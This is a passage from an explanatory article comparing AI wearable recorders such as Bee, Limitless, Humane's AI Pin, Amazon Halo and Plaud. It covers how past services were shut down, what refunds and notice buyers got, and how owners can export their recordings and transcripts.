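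9to5Mac reported that Limitless ended its service in several countries on December 5, 2025. Customers there had until December 19 to export their data. The company also closed Rewind, its older app for searching everything a user had seen on a computer.

The promise to the remaining owners expires at the end of December 2026. As of early December, no plan for January had been confirmed, so they would be wise to export their conversations now.

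Sacra's view that Meta's decision to wind down the pendant "signals the death of the category" was premature. Amazon launched the Frontier ten months later, and Apple has since put its own conversation summaries into test software for the Apple Watch. Large companies seem to want the idea and the engineers, but may have little use for the original device.

Bee's customers have fared better so far. Amazon kept selling the Pioneer after the takeover, added features to it and then released a successor. The difference probably comes mainly from what each buyer needed. Meta was already working on AI devices, while Amazon had no wearable for Bee to compete with.

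### The AI Pin's last ten days

Humane, a start-up founded by two former Apple employees, began shipping the AI Pin in April 2024. The small square device clipped to the wearer's chest, answered questions aloud and projected text onto the palm. It cost $699, plus $24 a month. It wasn't mainly a recorder, but it depended on its maker's servers as heavily as Bee does.

Reviewers found Humane's AI Pin slow and unreliable. The Verge reported that between May and August 2024 customers returned more pins than they bought. Siegler thinks the pin did badly because it was roughly ten times too complicated. Siegler was also unimpressed by the Rabbit R1, another AI gadget from 2024, which "gave good demo, but little else".

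In February 2025 HP agreed to pay $116 million for Humane's software, its patents and most of its staff. The deal didn't include the pins or their buyers. Humane told owners on February 18 that their pins would stop connecting to its servers on February 28. After that, a pin could still report its battery level but couldn't make a call or answer a question.

Humane offered refunds only for pins it had shipped since November 15, 2024. People who bought one in the first month lost the full $699 and their subscription fees. Owners had ten days to download their photos and notes before Humane deleted them.

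### How Amazon closed Halo

Halo is the best precedent for how Amazon might close Bee. Like the Frontier, the first Halo band, released in 2020, was a screenless wristband with microphones. It tracked sleep and exercise, and an optional feature called Tone analysed how the wearer's voice sounded to other people.

On April 26, 2023, Amazon announced that it would end Halo. The bands and the app stopped working on August 1. Amazon refunded devices bought in the previous 12 months and any prepaid subscription fees. Customers could download their health data until the shutdown, and Amazon said it would delete whatever was left.

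Amazon treated these customers much better than Humane treated its own, as it could afford to. But even a working band bought in early 2022 became useless after about a year and a half, and its buyer got no refund.

| Product | Notice before it stopped working | Refunds for devices | Time to save data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Halo, 2023 | About three months | Bought in the previous 12 months | About three months |
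| Humane AI Pin, 2025 | 10 days | Shipped in about the previous three months | 10 days |
| Limitless pendant, countries cut off in 2025 | None | Not confirmed | 14 days |
| Limitless pendant, elsewhere | Support promised through 2026 | Not confirmed | At least until the end of 2026 |

Bee has promised to keep existing features free for Pioneer owners, but that promise doesn't commit Amazon to running the service for any particular number of years.

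Few makers of connected devices do better at telling buyers how long support will last. In 2024, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission looked at the web pages for 184 such products and couldn't find out how long 89% of them would get software updates. Amazon could reassure buyers cheaply by naming a minimum support period for Bee and offering refunds if the service closed sooner.

Amazon seems unlikely to close Bee soon, since it has just launched two devices and a subscription. A shutdown is more likely in two or three years, when Amazon will know how many people kept paying for Bee Pro. Amazon might also replace Bee with a feature of Alexa+. Owners would then have to decide whether to move their memories into a system that Amazon may be able to read.

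### What would still work if a maker closed

If Amazon shut down Bee's servers, a Frontier would probably stop working as a recorder, because it can't transcribe speech itself and has no known storage for audio.

Bee owners can already export a full copy of their text, but they would have to do so before a shutdown, because they could not access the encrypted copies on Amazon's servers afterward. Even with three months' notice, people on the free plan could save only the last two weeks of summaries.

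Plaud's customers are in a stronger position. If Plaud's service ended, their recorders should still capture sound because they have their own storage, and free speech recognition software could transcribe the recordings. Customers would lose Plaud's summaries. They also normally copy recordings through Plaud's app, which might eventually stop working on newer phones, so they may want to check whether a computer can read a particular model directly.

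The next table covers all the devices compared. Its middle column is mostly inferred from how each device works, because no maker is known to have publicly tested its product this way. A dash means not confirmed as of December 2026.

| Device | What would probably still work | What owners can export |
|---|---|---|
| Bee Frontier | Almost nothing | Text |
| Bee Eclipse (not yet shipping) | Almost nothing | Text |
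| Plaud Note, Note Pro and NotePin | Recording, but not Plaud's transcripts or summaries | Audio and text |
| Pocket | — | — |
| Omi | Most functions, for someone able to run the software on another server | — |
| Friend | Almost nothing, because its chatbot runs online | — |
| Muse Charm | Almost nothing, because the Muse agent runs online | — |
| Stream | — | — |

Omi is the only one of these recorders that could plausibly keep all its functions after its maker closed, though most owners would need a volunteer to run a server for them. Owners of the other recorders can best protect their conversations by exporting them regularly. A Bee owner who did so every month would lose at most a month of conversations if the service shut down without warning.

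Exporting conversations makes them less private, because Bee's encryption protects them on its servers but not in a text file on a laptop. Anyone who borrows or steals the laptop could read about the friend's divorce, unless the owner has encrypted the disk.
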